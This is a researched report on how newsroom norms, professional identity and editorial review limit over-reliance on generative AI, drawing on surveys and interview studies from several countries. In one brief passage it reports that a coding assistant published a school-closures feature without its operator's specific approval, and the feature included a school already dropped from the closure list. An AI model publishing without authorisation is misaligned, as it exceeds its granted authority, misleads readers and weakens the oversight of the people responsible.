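# How editorial norms and reputation limit over-reliance on AI in newsrooms

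## How newsrooms check their work, and what over-reliance on AI means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound on request. Its best-known form is the chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists have used such tools to transcribe interviews, search documents, suggest headlines and write drafts. A chatbot can invent a quotation or attribute a real one to the wrong person. These errors, usually called hallucinations, read as fluently as accurate text.

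News organisations had ways of catching reporters' errors long before AI. Many of these are customs. For example, editors read the copy and ask how the reporter knows what it says, and reporters dread a correction with their name on it. Whether these customs also keep journalists from trusting AI too much depends on which errors each one catches and who has to be there to catch them. Both are easiest to see in an ordinary local story.

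### A council story, from the meeting to the correction

Suppose a town council meets to decide whether to close a branch library. After two hours of argument, the members vote five to four to postpone the decision until they have an estimate for repairing the roof. The reporter, the only person from the newspaper who saw the meeting, has to check what people claim against what happened by confirming the vote with the clerk, asking the member who changed sides why, and finding the budget paper behind a figure that somebody quoted from memory.

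The desk editor, who runs local coverage and probably assigned the story, reads it next. This editor checks whether the reporter has spoken to anyone who uses the library, whether the main news is the delay or that the council has no idea what the roof will cost, and whether the members who want the closure get a fair hearing. A copy editor (in Britain, a sub-editor) then goes through the text line by line, checking names, titles, dates, sums and phrases that might be defamatory, and often writes the headline. A tired person can easily turn an accurate headline, "Council votes on library closure", into a false one, "Council votes to close library".

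Someone with the authority to publish decides that the story is ready. On a small paper, this is often the desk editor again. After publication, readers check the story. The clerk writes in to say that the vote was five to three with one abstention. The editor confirms this, corrects the text and adds a note telling readers what was wrong.

Small newsrooms combine several of these jobs into one. Even with the full chain, editors mostly check a draft for consistency and compare it with reference works and what they know of the town. They seldom go back to the recording. This weakness matters for AI because an error already in the reporter's notes looks like a fact to the editors, who will catch it only if it conflicts with something they happen to know.

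### Where AI can enter

Newsrooms often use AI before anyone starts writing. Hearst Newspapers, whose papers include the San Francisco Chronicle and the Houston Chronicle, built a tool called Assembly to follow public meetings. According to O'Rourke's *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*, more than 200 small programs check government websites every hour for new meetings, and the system downloads and transcribes each recording. Reporters get an email when a chosen keyword turns up, and they can ask a chatbot for a summary or ask it questions about the transcript. Between May 2024 and April 2025, Assembly transcribed 13,119 hours of meetings and generated over 1,500 summaries at journalists' request. These figures come from the company and don't measure accuracy, only volume.

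AI transcripts can save reporters hours. A housing reporter at CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site, had to cover an eight-hour legislative hearing, and reading the AI transcript took two hours, according to the newsletter News Machines (2026). But a transcript can contain the kinds of errors that most damage a local paper. Nicholas De Leon, who runs the one-person site Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time, uses software to transcribe streamed council meetings. It can mangle Spanish-language names, he said in remarks cited in The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026).

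A newsroom that relies on transcripts also gives up its presence at meetings. City Bureau's *Why AI will never replace Documenters* argues for sending people because officials see them there, and because their steady attendance helped the group press the city of Chicago for better notice of meeting times and cancellations. City Bureau has a stake in the answer, since it runs the note-taking programme it is defending, but software still cannot transcribe a meeting that nobody recorded. Poynter (2026) reported that Chalkbeat Indiana, an education news site, uses AI to transcribe some meetings and sends reporters to the key ones.

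After the transcript, a journalist can use AI for the summary, the choice of angle, the draft, the headline and the fact-check. De Leon's software drafts the council report, which he then reads against the transcript, edits and approves. De Leon said that a coding assistant also once published a feature on proposed school closures without his specific approval, and that it included a school the district had already dropped from its closure list. He pulled the story and posted a replacement at the same address, with no note about the earlier version.

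### Tasks and judgements

Newsrooms use these tools both for tasks and for judgements. Transcription is a task, because anyone can check the transcript against the recording. Deciding what is true, newsworthy or fair is a judgement. For example, an editor has no such record to check when deciding whether the library story should lead on the delay or on the missing estimate. Delegation of judgement means letting a tool make decisions of this kind.

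The difference between giving AI a task and giving it a judgement is clear in extreme cases but harder to see in cases like summarising a meeting. A summary looks like a task because a reporter can check each sentence against the transcript. But every sentence can pass that check even if the summary leaves out the one exchange that mattered. How much judgement the reporter hands over depends on how they use the summary. Hearst's trainers tell reporters to return to the source before publishing anything from a meeting, and show them how to use the timestamps that link the transcript to the recording. Reporters who do this use the summary as an index, while those who write the story from the summary rely on the software's selection of what the meeting was about.

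De Leon has deliberately tested extreme reliance on AI. At The Raytrace, a video-game news site he also runs, he let software make decisions he had previously made himself, including which story to lead with and whether to email a company for comment. These are editorial judgements, even though they involve little writing.

Fact-checking needs particular care because it involves both finding evidence and judging whether a claim is true. A reporter checking a council member's claim about the cost of a roof can use a chatbot to find the budget paper, but a reporter who asks the chatbot whether the claim is true and prints the answer is relying on it for the judgment as well.

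### How common the use is

The best-documented figures come from the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a survey of 1,004 journalists conducted between August and November 2024. Researchers emailed 18,263 people chosen at random from a list of about 40,000 contacts, and kept only those who earned at least half their income from journalism or worked at it for at least 18 hours a week. Of those surveyed, 56% used AI professionally at least once a week (27% daily), and 16% had never used it for a journalistic task. The survey covered 31 tasks, several of which match points in the council story.

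| Point in the story | Task in the survey | UK journalists using AI for it at least monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Transcription or captioning | 49% |
| Copy-editing | Grammar checking or copy-editing | 30% |
| Background | Story research | 22% |
| Angle | Generating ideas, brainstorming | 16% |
| Headline | Generating parts of articles | 16% |
| Fact-check | Fact-checking, verification, assessing sources | 12% |
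| Draft | Generating first drafts | 10% |

The 56% figure covers more than chatbot use, because the researchers defined AI broadly enough to include old rule-based automation. It also comes from a question that listed tasks one by one. When the same journalists had answered a general question about AI a little earlier, only 34% reported weekly use and 36% said they never used it. The researchers attributed the difference to memory, since people remember more of what they do when they see it listed. The response rate was low, at 5.5% or somewhat higher. Compared with the census for England and Wales, the sample had too many men, who reported more AI use than women, and too many older journalists, who reported less than younger ones, so these two biases push the figure in opposite directions.

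Story research ranked fourth among the uses of AI that journalists reported for themselves, but eighth among the uses they had seen at their main outlet. The researchers suggest that some people may not feel comfortable telling colleagues about it. If this plausible guess is right, colleagues' opinions already influence how journalists behave, even if the effect is to make them keep quiet about using AI.

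The fieldwork is now two years old, and surveys from early 2026 point to wider use. Cision's *PR Emerges as the Primary Source for Journalists in High-Pressure Newsrooms* (2026) describes a January and February survey of 1,899 journalists across North America, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In that survey, 21% used no AI tools, down from 33% a year before, according to Abramo (2026), in *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*. Muck Rack, which like Cision sells software to the public relations trade, found that 82% used at least one of the AI tools it listed, up from 77%, as Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade* (2026) reported. Muck Rack's 897 respondents were mostly in the United States, MediaPost noted. An Australian survey that asked only about generative AI found lower use but a steeper rise, from 37% in 2024 to 54% of 803 journalists,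 according to Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* (2026).

These numbers don't continue the British series, because the definitions and samples differ, but they all point in the same direction. The 10% figure for first drafts is probably out of date too, since drafting was among the most common purposes of the 160 newsroom AI projects from 2022 to 2025 that the Cronkite School's *A Field Report* catalogued.

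Newsrooms use AI widely but have not yet turned the work over to it. In a 2026 survey of 448 people in newsrooms across 86 countries, most of them editors or executives, 78% reported AI use for transcription and translation. Only 10% used agents, software that carries out a job by itself, for those tasks, according to Mayhew (2026), in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*. The gap is wider among American local media, where 97% use AI assistants and 16% have built AI into repeatable business processes, according to Editor and Publisher's *Local media widely adopts AI*. For the most part, then, a person still handles AI output before it reaches the reader, so it matters how carefully that person checks it.

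Abramo concludes from the pattern of AI use that humans still control the story itself, but his own figures make that less certain. The most common use in the Cision survey was brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%), followed by research and fact-checking (43%). The angle is a large part of what distinguishes one story from another. A reporter who asks AI for ten angles and picks one still makes the final choice, but may have let the software determine the options.

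### What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong or unsuitable AI output because nobody checked it as the task required. It is one of four possible outcomes when an AI tool gives a journalist output.

| | Journalist accepts it | Journalist rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Sound use | Needless rejection: the journalist repeats the work, or a true detail drops out |
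| **AI output is wrong or unsuitable** | Over-reliance, if the check fell short of what the task required | A good catch |

Needless rejection belongs in the table because a newsroom could eliminate over-reliance by refusing every AI suggestion. Suppose the transcript of the library meeting has thirty-eight of the forty speakers' names right. A reporter who accepts them all prints two errors. Throwing the transcript away avoids those errors, but the reporter then has to type out thirty-eight names that were already correct, and may run out of time to call the clerk. It is more sensible to compare the forty names with the sign-up sheet, which takes a few minutes. A safeguard works if it leads journalists to check in this way, which blanket distrust of AI would not do.

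In the definition, "unsuitable" output includes accurate material that should not be published, such as a sentence naming a twelve-year-old who spoke during public comments. "As the task required" means that the standard varies with the use. A reporter can rely on a rough transcript to find when the roof was discussed, but needs to check a direct quotation against the recording. The phrase also excludes errors that survive proper checking. If the reporter replays the recording and calls the clerk, and the clerk is mistaken too, the paper has published an error without over-relying on AI.

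The table sorts outcomes, which don't reliably show whether a reporter checks the tool's work. A reporter who never checks will still land in the top left-hand box whenever the tool is right, which with a good tool is most of the time. Counting published errors therefore underestimates how often reporters accept output carelessly. As the tool improves, reporters see fewer mistakes that would remind them to keep checking. People already tend to accept a machine's suggestion and look less hard for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.

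### Who holds editorial authority

Over-reliance concerns a single piece of output, but when it becomes routine, editorial authority may shift too. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) defines editorial authority as a combination of three things: decision rights (who chooses what gets published), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge people accept as legitimate) and responsibility (who has to answer for the result). In the library story, the desk editor decides to run the piece, readers believe the account of the vote because a reporter was there and the paper has checked it, and the editor and reporter both answer to the clerk who writes in.

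AI can leave journalists responsible for a story while giving them less control over how it was produced. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that language models gain authority in newsrooms gradually, through daily work, without anyone formally deciding to grant it. A draft in the house style looks as if an editor has already reviewed it, because until recently house style was a sign of editing. Rewriting a draft thoroughly can also take more effort than starting afresh, so the model's first framing tends to survive.

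This is an interpretation of 209 publications, and its authors acknowledge that other reviewers might have organised the same material differently. Newsrooms can use it to decide what to look for, but it doesn't establish how far the drift has gone. In some places, the drift is easy to see. Daily News, a company that supplies AI-written town papers to local franchisees, had forty-five titles at the start of December 2026, and eleven of them had no local editor, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*. Its articles are bylined to a desk, such as the business desk, instead of a reporter.

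### Informal safeguards

Laws, contracts, technical controls and informal safeguards might all keep authority with people. A court or regulator can punish a breach of the law, and a party to a contract can enforce it. A technical control makes an act impossible, as when a publishing system blocks a story until a second person has signed it off. An informal safeguard limits behaviour through habit, identity or reputation, without legal or technical enforcement. In newsrooms, these safeguards draw on editorial norms, the expectations journalists share about how to make news, which they maintain mainly by approving or disapproving of one another's work.

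Newsroom AI guidelines rely on the same norms. According to Poynter, the broadcaster Nexstar, for example, tells its journalists not to let AI replace human judgement. Someone at the station still has to recognise when a reporter has let that happen.

Three informal safeguards matter most. The first is professional identity. A reporter who believes the job is to find out what happened will be reluctant to treat a summary as a substitute for the meeting itself. The second is review by colleagues. This is partly formal, since many newsrooms require a second reader, but no rule can determine how carefully that person reads. The third is reputation, both the journalist's own and the outlet's among its readers.

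All three act only on people. De Leon's coding assistant had no career or standing among colleagues to protect. After the school closures story, he required his explicit approval for any change that readers could see, instead of appealing to the assistant's professionalism.

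## How journalists' professional identity limits what they hand over to AI

A journalist's professional identity is their idea of what the job is and what doing it well involves. It can lead a reporter to check a chatbot's account of a library vote even if nobody would notice a skipped check. Reporters keep this safeguard wherever they work, but it covers only the tasks they regard as journalism.

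### How the limit forms

Reporters learn what counts as real journalism largely by doing it among other journalists. For example, a reporter whose editor keeps asking "How do you know?" eventually asks the same question before filing a story. *Journalistic Agency and Power in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska, 2025) describes how reporters develop judgement by repeatedly finding and checking stories, while peers, employers and audiences shape their sense of what is worth reporting.

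Journalists use their idea of the job to sort tasks. Sociologists call this boundary work, in which members of a profession draw a line between what belongs to it and what doesn't. In *The Great Wall of the Press*, Kuai and Karlsson (2026) found from interviews with 19 Chinese journalists in 2024 that they used AI for routine work such as transcription, translation and summaries, and reserved judgement and interpretation for people.

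Journalists often gladly hand routine tasks to AI. Canadian interviewees in *There's a Rule Book in my Head* (Misri, Blanchett and Lindgren, 2025) called these tasks "grunt work". One was happy to let software arrange the home page: "None of us became editors to move articles up and down the page." Handing over such tasks can even strengthen journalists' professional identity by leaving more time for the work they value, but giving up that core work would threaten it.

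Colleagues help limit what journalists hand over to AI. Oh and Jung (2025) note in *Harmonizing Traditional Journalistic Values With Emerging AI Technologies* that people's identity at work depends partly on social recognition. A reporter earns this recognition by getting a council member to explain a changed vote, and risks losing it by filing a chatbot's guess instead. At one Chinese municipal newspaper, a journalist who had briefly tried AI writing said the "machine trace" was obvious and the text fell below the newsroom's standards.

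This last step is the least well documented, since interviewees talk more about their own standards than about colleagues praising or shaming anyone. Approval can also encourage AI use. Kuai and Karlsson found that "embracing AI" had become a political assignment at some Chinese state media, which showed off AI productions at internal training sessions.

### Controlled change in Dutch media

The most optimistic account of this process comes from the Netherlands. For *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers between May and August 2023, at organisations including the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC. Their central term comes from an editor-in-chief who expected "a controlled change" in which AI would support journalism without replacing it. They argue that journalists set the terms on which AI enters the newsroom, and do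 so in three ways.

One approach is to write guidelines that the newsroom expects to revise. An editor called the house protocol a "living document" and described bringing data scientists onto the news floor to explain what AI could do. The journalists still had to decide where to set the ethical limits. In such conversations, colleagues can dispute each other's private views of what is proper.

Journalists also experiment with AI tools to find out whether they are useful. In one newsroom, they drew up a wish list for the IT department and arranged an evening to write prompts together. Another journalist asked ChatGPT to suggest articles marking a year of war in Ukraine, and only some of its ten suggestions were helpful.

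The remaining part is critical assessment. Journalists judge what the tools can do and how using them would affect the work. A technology journalist objected to having a model summarise a 30-page report: "You leave the thinking, which is the journalists' work, to a model." He said he was paid to think and to read documents critically.

Dodds and colleagues conclude that journalists don't see AI as an inherent threat to their authority and are recasting themselves as supervisors and critical interpreters of its output. They argue that this scrutiny helps prevent over-reliance. Their interviews show that journalists intend to scrutinise AI, but not whether they catch its errors. Several interviewees also held posts such as editor-in-chief or innovation manager, and people in charge of a change have some reason to describe it as controlled. A Norwegian election study has since challenged their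 argument.

Two of the Dutch interviewees, both with a strong professional identity, differed on whether to hand similar tasks over to AI. The technology journalist treated summarising as central to the job, while the other interviewee pasted links into an AI tool to get a quick recap of the night's events in Ukraine. The same interviewee said that a journalist is someone who checks what they write and talks to real people.

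### Shared rules that nobody wrote down

Three other interview studies from about the same time help show what the Dutch findings depend on. Misri and colleagues interviewed people in 11 Canadian newsrooms over a year that began before ChatGPT's release. Cools and de Vreese (2025), in *From Automation to Transformation with AI-Tools*, interviewed staff at one Danish company, Berlingske Media, including some from its legal, advertising and IT departments. Cools and Diakopoulos, in *Uses of Generative AI in the Newsroom*, chose journalists who described themselves as early adopters.

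| Study | Interviews | Tasks some interviewees would hand over | Work they kept for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodds and colleagues | 13 in Dutch media, May–August 2023 | Transcription, quick recaps, story ideas | Checking facts, talking to sources |
| Misri and colleagues | 13 in Canada, July 2022–July 2023 | Arranging the home page, simple stories from data | Overriding the software, correcting its errors |
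| Cools and de Vreese | 14 at Berlingske Media, May 2023 | Transcription, translation, summaries | Verification |
| Cools and Diakopoulos | 15 at Berlingske Media, NOS and NRC, May–June 2023 | Transcription, search optimisation | Verification, political analysis, scoops |

The similar answers are weaker confirmation than answers from separate samples would be, because some people may appear in both studies. Eight of the early adopters worked at Berlingske Media, where Cools and de Vreese were interviewing at the same time. NOS and NRC are also in the Dutch sample.

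Journalists in Canada took much about their ethical standards for granted. One said, "There's a rule book in my head", and another was sure that journalists elsewhere followed the same standards but offered no way of confirming it. A third relied on the hiring process to select people with the same ethics, and couldn't think of a colleague in 14 years whose ethics were objectionable. Some newsroom leaders saw no need to mention AI in their codes because they thought the existing principles covered it.

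Misri and colleagues use the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's word *doxa* for rules that members of a field take for granted. Journalists can apply such rules quickly, without consulting anyone, but two people can believe they share a rule and never discover that they apply it differently. People in the same Canadian newsroom disagreed about which decisions software was already making, including where stories appeared and which ones readers had to pay for. One journalist tried to show the researchers how the newsroom labelled an AI-generated story and found that it had no label.

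The Canadians avoided AI projects that involved "judgment calls", and gave water quality at local beaches and community crime reports as examples of safe subjects. But Misri and colleagues question whether a newsroom should pass on government and police data without scrutinizing it. A journalist who treats a crime report as routine has already decided to trust the police's figures.

Berlingske Media had no AI guidelines when the interviews took place. Staff had asked in a meeting how far they could experiment but got no clear answer, and one interviewee said people were "just using it". Even so, interviewees mostly ruled out AI for verification, though they saw uses for it in gathering, producing and distributing news. One explained that a journalist puts their name on a story because they have checked it.

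According to Cools and Diakopoulos, the early adopters based their choices about AI on journalistic intuition and gut feeling. They mostly agreed that verification was a core task, but one found AI useful for cross-checking statements under time pressure and compared it to "a second pair of eyes". To check the tools, two looked up specific claims in a search engine, while another asked only questions they could already answer. This last method keeps invented facts out of the paper but gives the journalist little new information.

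Gut feeling can still be good judgement. An experienced journalist may notice that a quotation sounds wrong before they can say why. But journalists developed these instincts by dealing with people. An evasive council member may hesitate or change the subject, whereas a chatbot can give a false budget figure in the same confident wording as a true one.

### How the line moves

Cools and Diakopoulos leave open where the core of journalism begins. Journalists' reasons for keeping AI out of that core also matter. One Berlingske interviewee refused to verify facts with AI on the grounds that fact-checking is inherently human and that AI might hallucinate. Better tools would weaken only the second reason. Refusing was easy in 2023, when another interviewee had received a ChatGPT answer claiming that the war in Ukraine hadn't happened. Interviews from that spring therefore can't show how much of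 the refusal came from loyalty to the craft and how much from reasonable distrust of unreliable software.

The "machine trace" has the same weakness. A journalist who rejects AI text because it sounds mechanical no longer has that reason once the text sounds natural, even if it is no more accurate.

Journalists may now be changing which tasks they keep from AI. Research and fact-checking was among the most common uses of AI in the Cision survey from early 2026, although that category doesn't show how many journalists went beyond research. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from interviews with 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. One of them, a journalist in China, had given early background research to ChatGPT and Claude, which helped her form a first idea of the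 story and of angles nobody had covered. She found many mistakes and did not use all of the material directly, but the tools had still influenced what she thought the story might be.

Most of the people Yu and colleagues interviewed said they would let AI change a story's form, such as its length, language or tone, as long as people controlled its meaning. A production worker at a German public broadcaster showed how hard this is with an example in which one word changes the meaning. Saying that people "opened their shops again" is neutral, but saying that they "could open" them suggests that something had prevented it.

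The researchers then tested the distinction by having language models rewrite 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. In each article, they had first marked two to four pieces of information that a reader needed in order to understand it. The rewrites generally kept the main idea but only about 75% of the marked information. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this by about five percentage points on average. Another language model did most of the scoring, and it agreed well with a human check of 103 of its decisions. In the library story, a journalist who delegated only the form might still lose part of the meaning, because the rewrite could tell readers that the council had postponed the closure but not that it was waiting for a repair estimate.

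What journalists are willing to hand over to AI can also change when they redefine their profession. *A Little of that Human Touch* (Møller, van Dalen and Skovsgaard, 2025) examined how ordinary Danish journalists redefine their expertise in response to AI. This can be reasonable, since few people would say that transcribing a recording makes someone a journalist. But if journalists always define their core work as whatever software cannot yet do, their identity no longer limits what they hand over. Much of their work is routine, as *Reinforce readjust reclaim*, a theoretical article on news automation, points out, so they could give up a great deal of it while sincerely believing that they had kept the essential part.

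### From author to validator

A journalist can stop being the author of their stories without noticing, because each step is small. Suppose the library reporter writes the story and asks a chatbot to tidy one paragraph. A few weeks later, the reporter asks for an opening sentence, and then for a full draft from the transcript, which they read, correct and file. It still feels like their own work, because they chose the story, gave the instructions and changed some of the words. But by then the reporter has become a validator, someone who approves or rejects text they did not write.

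An author has to decide what each sentence will claim, which shows them what they don't know. A validator looks for something wrong in finished sentences, so they can easily miss what the draft leaves out.

Yu and colleagues describe a case that falls between the two roles. An editor at a German public broadcaster used AI to draft replies to audience complaints. She told it about the colleague who had written the disputed article, specified what the reply should include, and then checked whether the draft was what she wanted. She also removed phrases typical of AI. Yu and colleagues reasonably see this as professional judgement, since she supplied knowledge the model lacked. But removing AI phrases makes a text sound more like its editor even if its claims are wrong, so an editor can feel more like the author without having checked the text more thoroughly.

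Dodds and colleagues treat the move to supervision as a sign that journalists' authority can adapt, but Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska are more worried about it. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, a newsroom relies on AI completely and the journalist becomes a "supervising bystander" who no longer practises the craft first-hand. They expect this journalist to become worse at judging the AI's output. Newcomers would also stop learning the profession from colleagues in the traditional way, so the professional identity would no longer be passed on.

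This is a thought experiment, and the paper also describes a hybrid newsroom in which journalists keep monitoring the tools and intervening. One of the early adopters had a similar fear and limited their use of generative AI because they expected to "unlearn" any skill it took over. None of the interview studies measured how much validators still feel like authors, so it is unclear how common the illusion is.

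### Use that colleagues don't see

If colleagues look down on a use of AI, a journalist can avoid it or keep quiet about it. In the Reuters Institute's British survey, story research ranked higher among journalists' own uses of AI than among the uses they had seen at their outlet. Some journalists may be keeping quiet about using AI for research, but research on one person's screen is also harder for colleagues to notice than a transcription system the whole newsroom shares. The survey can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

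Some AI use at work happens without the employer's approval. The editor who drafted replies to complaints told Yu and colleagues that her employer restricted which tools she could use, and that she might use her own AI at work because the approved one didn't meet all her needs. In a Salesforce survey of 14,000 workers in 14 countries, which Cools and Diakopoulos cite, 28% used generative AI at work, and more than half of those did so without their employer's formal approval. Few of these workers were probably journalists, and people who use an unapproved tool don't necessarily hide it from their colleagues.

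When journalists hide their AI use, it probably does the most harm to the work the norm is meant to protect. A reporter has little reason to conceal an AI transcript, but may well conceal that a chatbot chose the angle of a story. An editor who doesn't know this won't ask what other angles there were. Hiding AI use can also make the norm look stronger than it is, because reporters who use AI privately may each believe that their colleagues don't. The Canadian interviewees' confidence in one another is untested, so it doesn't show whether their colleagues follow the norm or hide their AI use.

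Journalists who hide their AI use from colleagues may also hide it from researchers, even in anonymous interviews. Of the 58 people Misri and colleagues approached, 13 agreed to talk. Interviews are poor evidence of what journalists do on deadline, though they are good evidence of norms, which consist of what journalists think they ought to do.

### Why identity still matters

The best argument for relying on professional identity is that it works without supervision. No editor can watch every prompt, and a rule written this year may not cover next year's tool. Berlingske Media's staff had no guidelines and no clear answer from management, yet those interviewed had largely reached the same view on verification. The German editor who worked around her employer's restrictions on AI still checked the resulting draft against her own standards.

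The argument is right that professional identity can limit AI use before formal approval does. Approval usually comes at the end, after much of the judgement has gone into the research and the choice of angle, and during that earlier work the reporter's conscience may be the only check. The argument is less convincing about how reliable that check is, because the views of 14 people don't bind a whole company, and Berlingske had a case of invented quotations in 2026.

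Professional identity also helps only if journalists recognise a decision as editorial. When AI research left out sources or perspectives, the people Yu and colleagues interviewed mostly treated it as a technical fault and tried a better prompt. They worried about narrowing what readers see, but seldom thought of their own research in those terms. In one example of such an omission, the researchers asked three AI systems an open question whose answer was in a publicly available German investigation. Two didn't find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones, but all three answered correctly once the researchers supplied the investigation's web address. Even a conscientious reporter couldn't have supplied it without already knowing about the investigation.

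A journalist who sees the problem may still lack the means to deal with it. A junior journalist at a Chinese state-affiliated outlet told Yu and colleagues, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far." This journalist could show that every sentence in an article had a source.

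## Editorial review as a check on AI output

An editor still has to approve a story when the reporter runs out of time to verify it or doesn't notice that a chatbot has made an editorial choice. In editorial review, someone other than the writer reads, questions and corrects a story before publication. Newsrooms developed this process for drafts that people wrote, and editors learned to look for signs of trouble that AI text often lacks.

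### What a reviewer does with an AI-assisted draft

Suppose the library reporter pastes the meeting transcript into a chatbot and files the result after light editing. The draft opens: "Councillors voted five to four to postpone the closure of the branch library after residents spoke out against it." The vote and the delay are right, but the council postponed the closure because it was waiting for a roof estimate, not because residents objected. The reason in the draft is plausible, so the desk editor can't find the mistake just by reading.

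When an editor asks "How do you know?" about an ordinary draft, the reporter answers from memory or notes. A reporter who used a chatbot may not know which sentences rest on their own reporting and which came from the software, so the editor must first ask what the tool did. Someone then has to check the quotations against the recording, the names and sums against the documents, and any claim about motive against what a person said.

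These checks cover only what is in the draft. To notice what is missing, the editor needs the transcript or a conversation with someone who was at the meeting. It helps to have that conversation before reading the draft, because afterwards the editor will tend to think of the meeting in the order the draft presents it. A thorough review can easily use up the time the reporter saved.

### Why fluent text lowers an editor's guard

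A colleague's draft gives an editor clues about what to check. A vague paragraph often means the reporting was thin, and an editor who knows that a reporter is careless with figures will check them. AI text, however, reads just as smoothly where the source transcript doesn't support it as where it does.

House style adds to the problem by making a draft look already edited. Sorrentino and colleagues explain that language models can reproduce an outlet's vocabulary, stock attributions such as "according to sources" and way of ranking facts. A chatbot can also generate justifications for its choices, for example that the selected sources "ensure balance". An editor who reads this may feel that they have examined the choice when they have only read more generated text.

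*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how people edit AI text, describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. An error of commission is accepting wrong information, as when an editor prints the wrong reason for the library vote. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem that the AI missed, as when an editor never asks about the roof because the draft didn't mention it.

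However, the same paper cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators favoured texts labelled as human over identical ones labelled as AI-generated. Without labels, they struggled to tell human and AI texts apart. An editor may therefore be cautious about AI text but have no reason to apply that caution unless the reporter mentions using AI. The experiments measured how people rated the texts, so they don't show whether a label would help an editor find mistakes.

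*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-week study at a university journalism department. Five student journalists used a tool built on the language model GPT-4 to turn web articles into scripts for short news videos. A faculty member acting as editor reviewed each video, decided whether to publish it, and judged whether each problem came from the AI or the student. Of the problems that reached her, the AI had introduced 11 of the 15 major ones, which meant reshooting the whole video, and 15 of the 19 minor ones.

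The students had spoken these lines on camera, so they couldn't have missed them by skimming. One line was "a little bird told me", which is a poor way to attribute information in a news video. When asked why they kept such phrases, students typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the tool in a shorter study also accepted poor suggestions. Wang and colleagues think the journalists deferred to the AI because making this kind of video was new to them.

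Most of the problems concerned tone, length or clarity, and few concerned facts. The students let the AI's mistakes through, and a separate reader caught them. The figures don't show that the AI made more mistakes than the students, because the students had used the tool for 20 of their 26 videos, about the same proportion as the AI's share of the problems. The total also excludes any problems the reader missed, since she did the counting. The students seem to have learned from her criticism, as all of their first videos needed major changes and later ones generally needed fewer.

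### The Norwegian election quizzes

In *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) studied editorial review under more pressure, during Norway's parliamentary election of 8 September 2025. They followed the country's four largest news organisations by digital readership: the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the tabloids VG and Dagbladet. Between January and November 2025, they conducted 13 interviews with nine people. They interviewed the manager responsible for AI at each organisation before the campaign and again after the election, and spoke once to each of five journalists who worked on the outlets' election quizzes.

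The researchers chose an election because journalists should be especially careful during a campaign, so errors that get through then probably get through at other times too. This makes sense as far as effort goes, but a campaign also keeps experienced political journalists busy, which can leave less experienced people to do the other work.

At the start of the year, managers at three of the organisations wanted chatbots to answer voters' questions, and those at the two broadcasters wanted AI to fact-check live debates. Most of these plans failed in testing. NRK's manager said a debate might contain 300 claims, of which perhaps three were worth checking, and the system couldn't pick them out. The newsrooms turned instead to internal tools. VG told its journalists to run new ideas through an AI service before discussing them with a colleague.

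All four newsrooms had trained their staff and required a person to approve AI-generated material before publication. The managers relied on journalists' critical instincts to make this rule work. Dagbladet's manager said source criticism should be "part of the spinal cord" in this profession.

The quizzes tested that confidence. The journalists who made them used generative AI for the first time. Each quiz asked voters about political issues and showed which parties agreed with them. People completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, VG's 2.2 million and TV2's 918,000, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

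| Newsroom | Quiz maker | Main uses of AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRK | The most experienced of those interviewed | Translating his own text, searching party programmes | He dropped the tool after finding errors, some of them serious |
| TV2 | A student intern with political experience outside journalism | Searching party programmes, generating summaries | Her use of AI led to four or five errors, and a colleague caught a slanted phrase |
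| Dagbladet | A journalist new to the quiz | Suggesting topics, summarising, weighting parties on a scale | He compared two AI systems and checked facts where they disagreed |
| VG | A journalist new to the quiz | Suggesting questions, simplifying the language | At least one AI-generated question went in without rewording |

TV2 gave the quiz to an intern because its experienced political journalists had other work. She had training in assessing AI output and asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but she didn't consistently check the others. This was a sensible way to catch obvious mistakes, though it offered little protection against plausible ones. She took responsibility for the four or five errors and said she would have preferred to do the work manually if she'd had time.

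One AI-generated question contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. The intern, who said she wasn't very good at economic policy, didn't recognise it as slanted. An economics journalist noticed the slant when the intern sent the quiz round for comments, and the intern removed the phrase. Checking the question against a source might not have revealed the problem, because the phrase was politically loaded, not factually false.

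NRK had added parties and questions to its quiz because it expected AI to save time. The quiz maker found that correcting the tool took longer than doing the tasks himself, so he abandoned it. He knew enough to see that the tool was failing, but the newsroom's mistaken forecast still left him with "an insane amount of work".

Reisjå and Løvlie dispute the claim by Dodds and colleagues that Dutch journalists were bringing AI into their newsrooms through "controlled change". They found much of the same behaviour in Norway, including guidelines, experiments and some critical assessment. The Norwegian newsrooms also showed control by shelving chatbots that fell short of their standards. But Dodds and colleagues see AI as a complement to human expertise, while the Norwegian newsrooms partly used it as a substitute, by assigning the quizzes to people who might not have got the job without AI.

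That last point is partly conjecture, since TV2's busy newsroom might have given the quiz to an intern anyway. The two studies also rest on different evidence. The Dutch interviewees described testing AI tools and what they learned, whereas the Norwegian quiz makers described using AI on one finished product. The cases of the economics journalist and the NRK quiz maker could support controlled change, but control worked there only because people with the right knowledge were involved. The intern's other errors show how little the guidelines and training achieved without such people.

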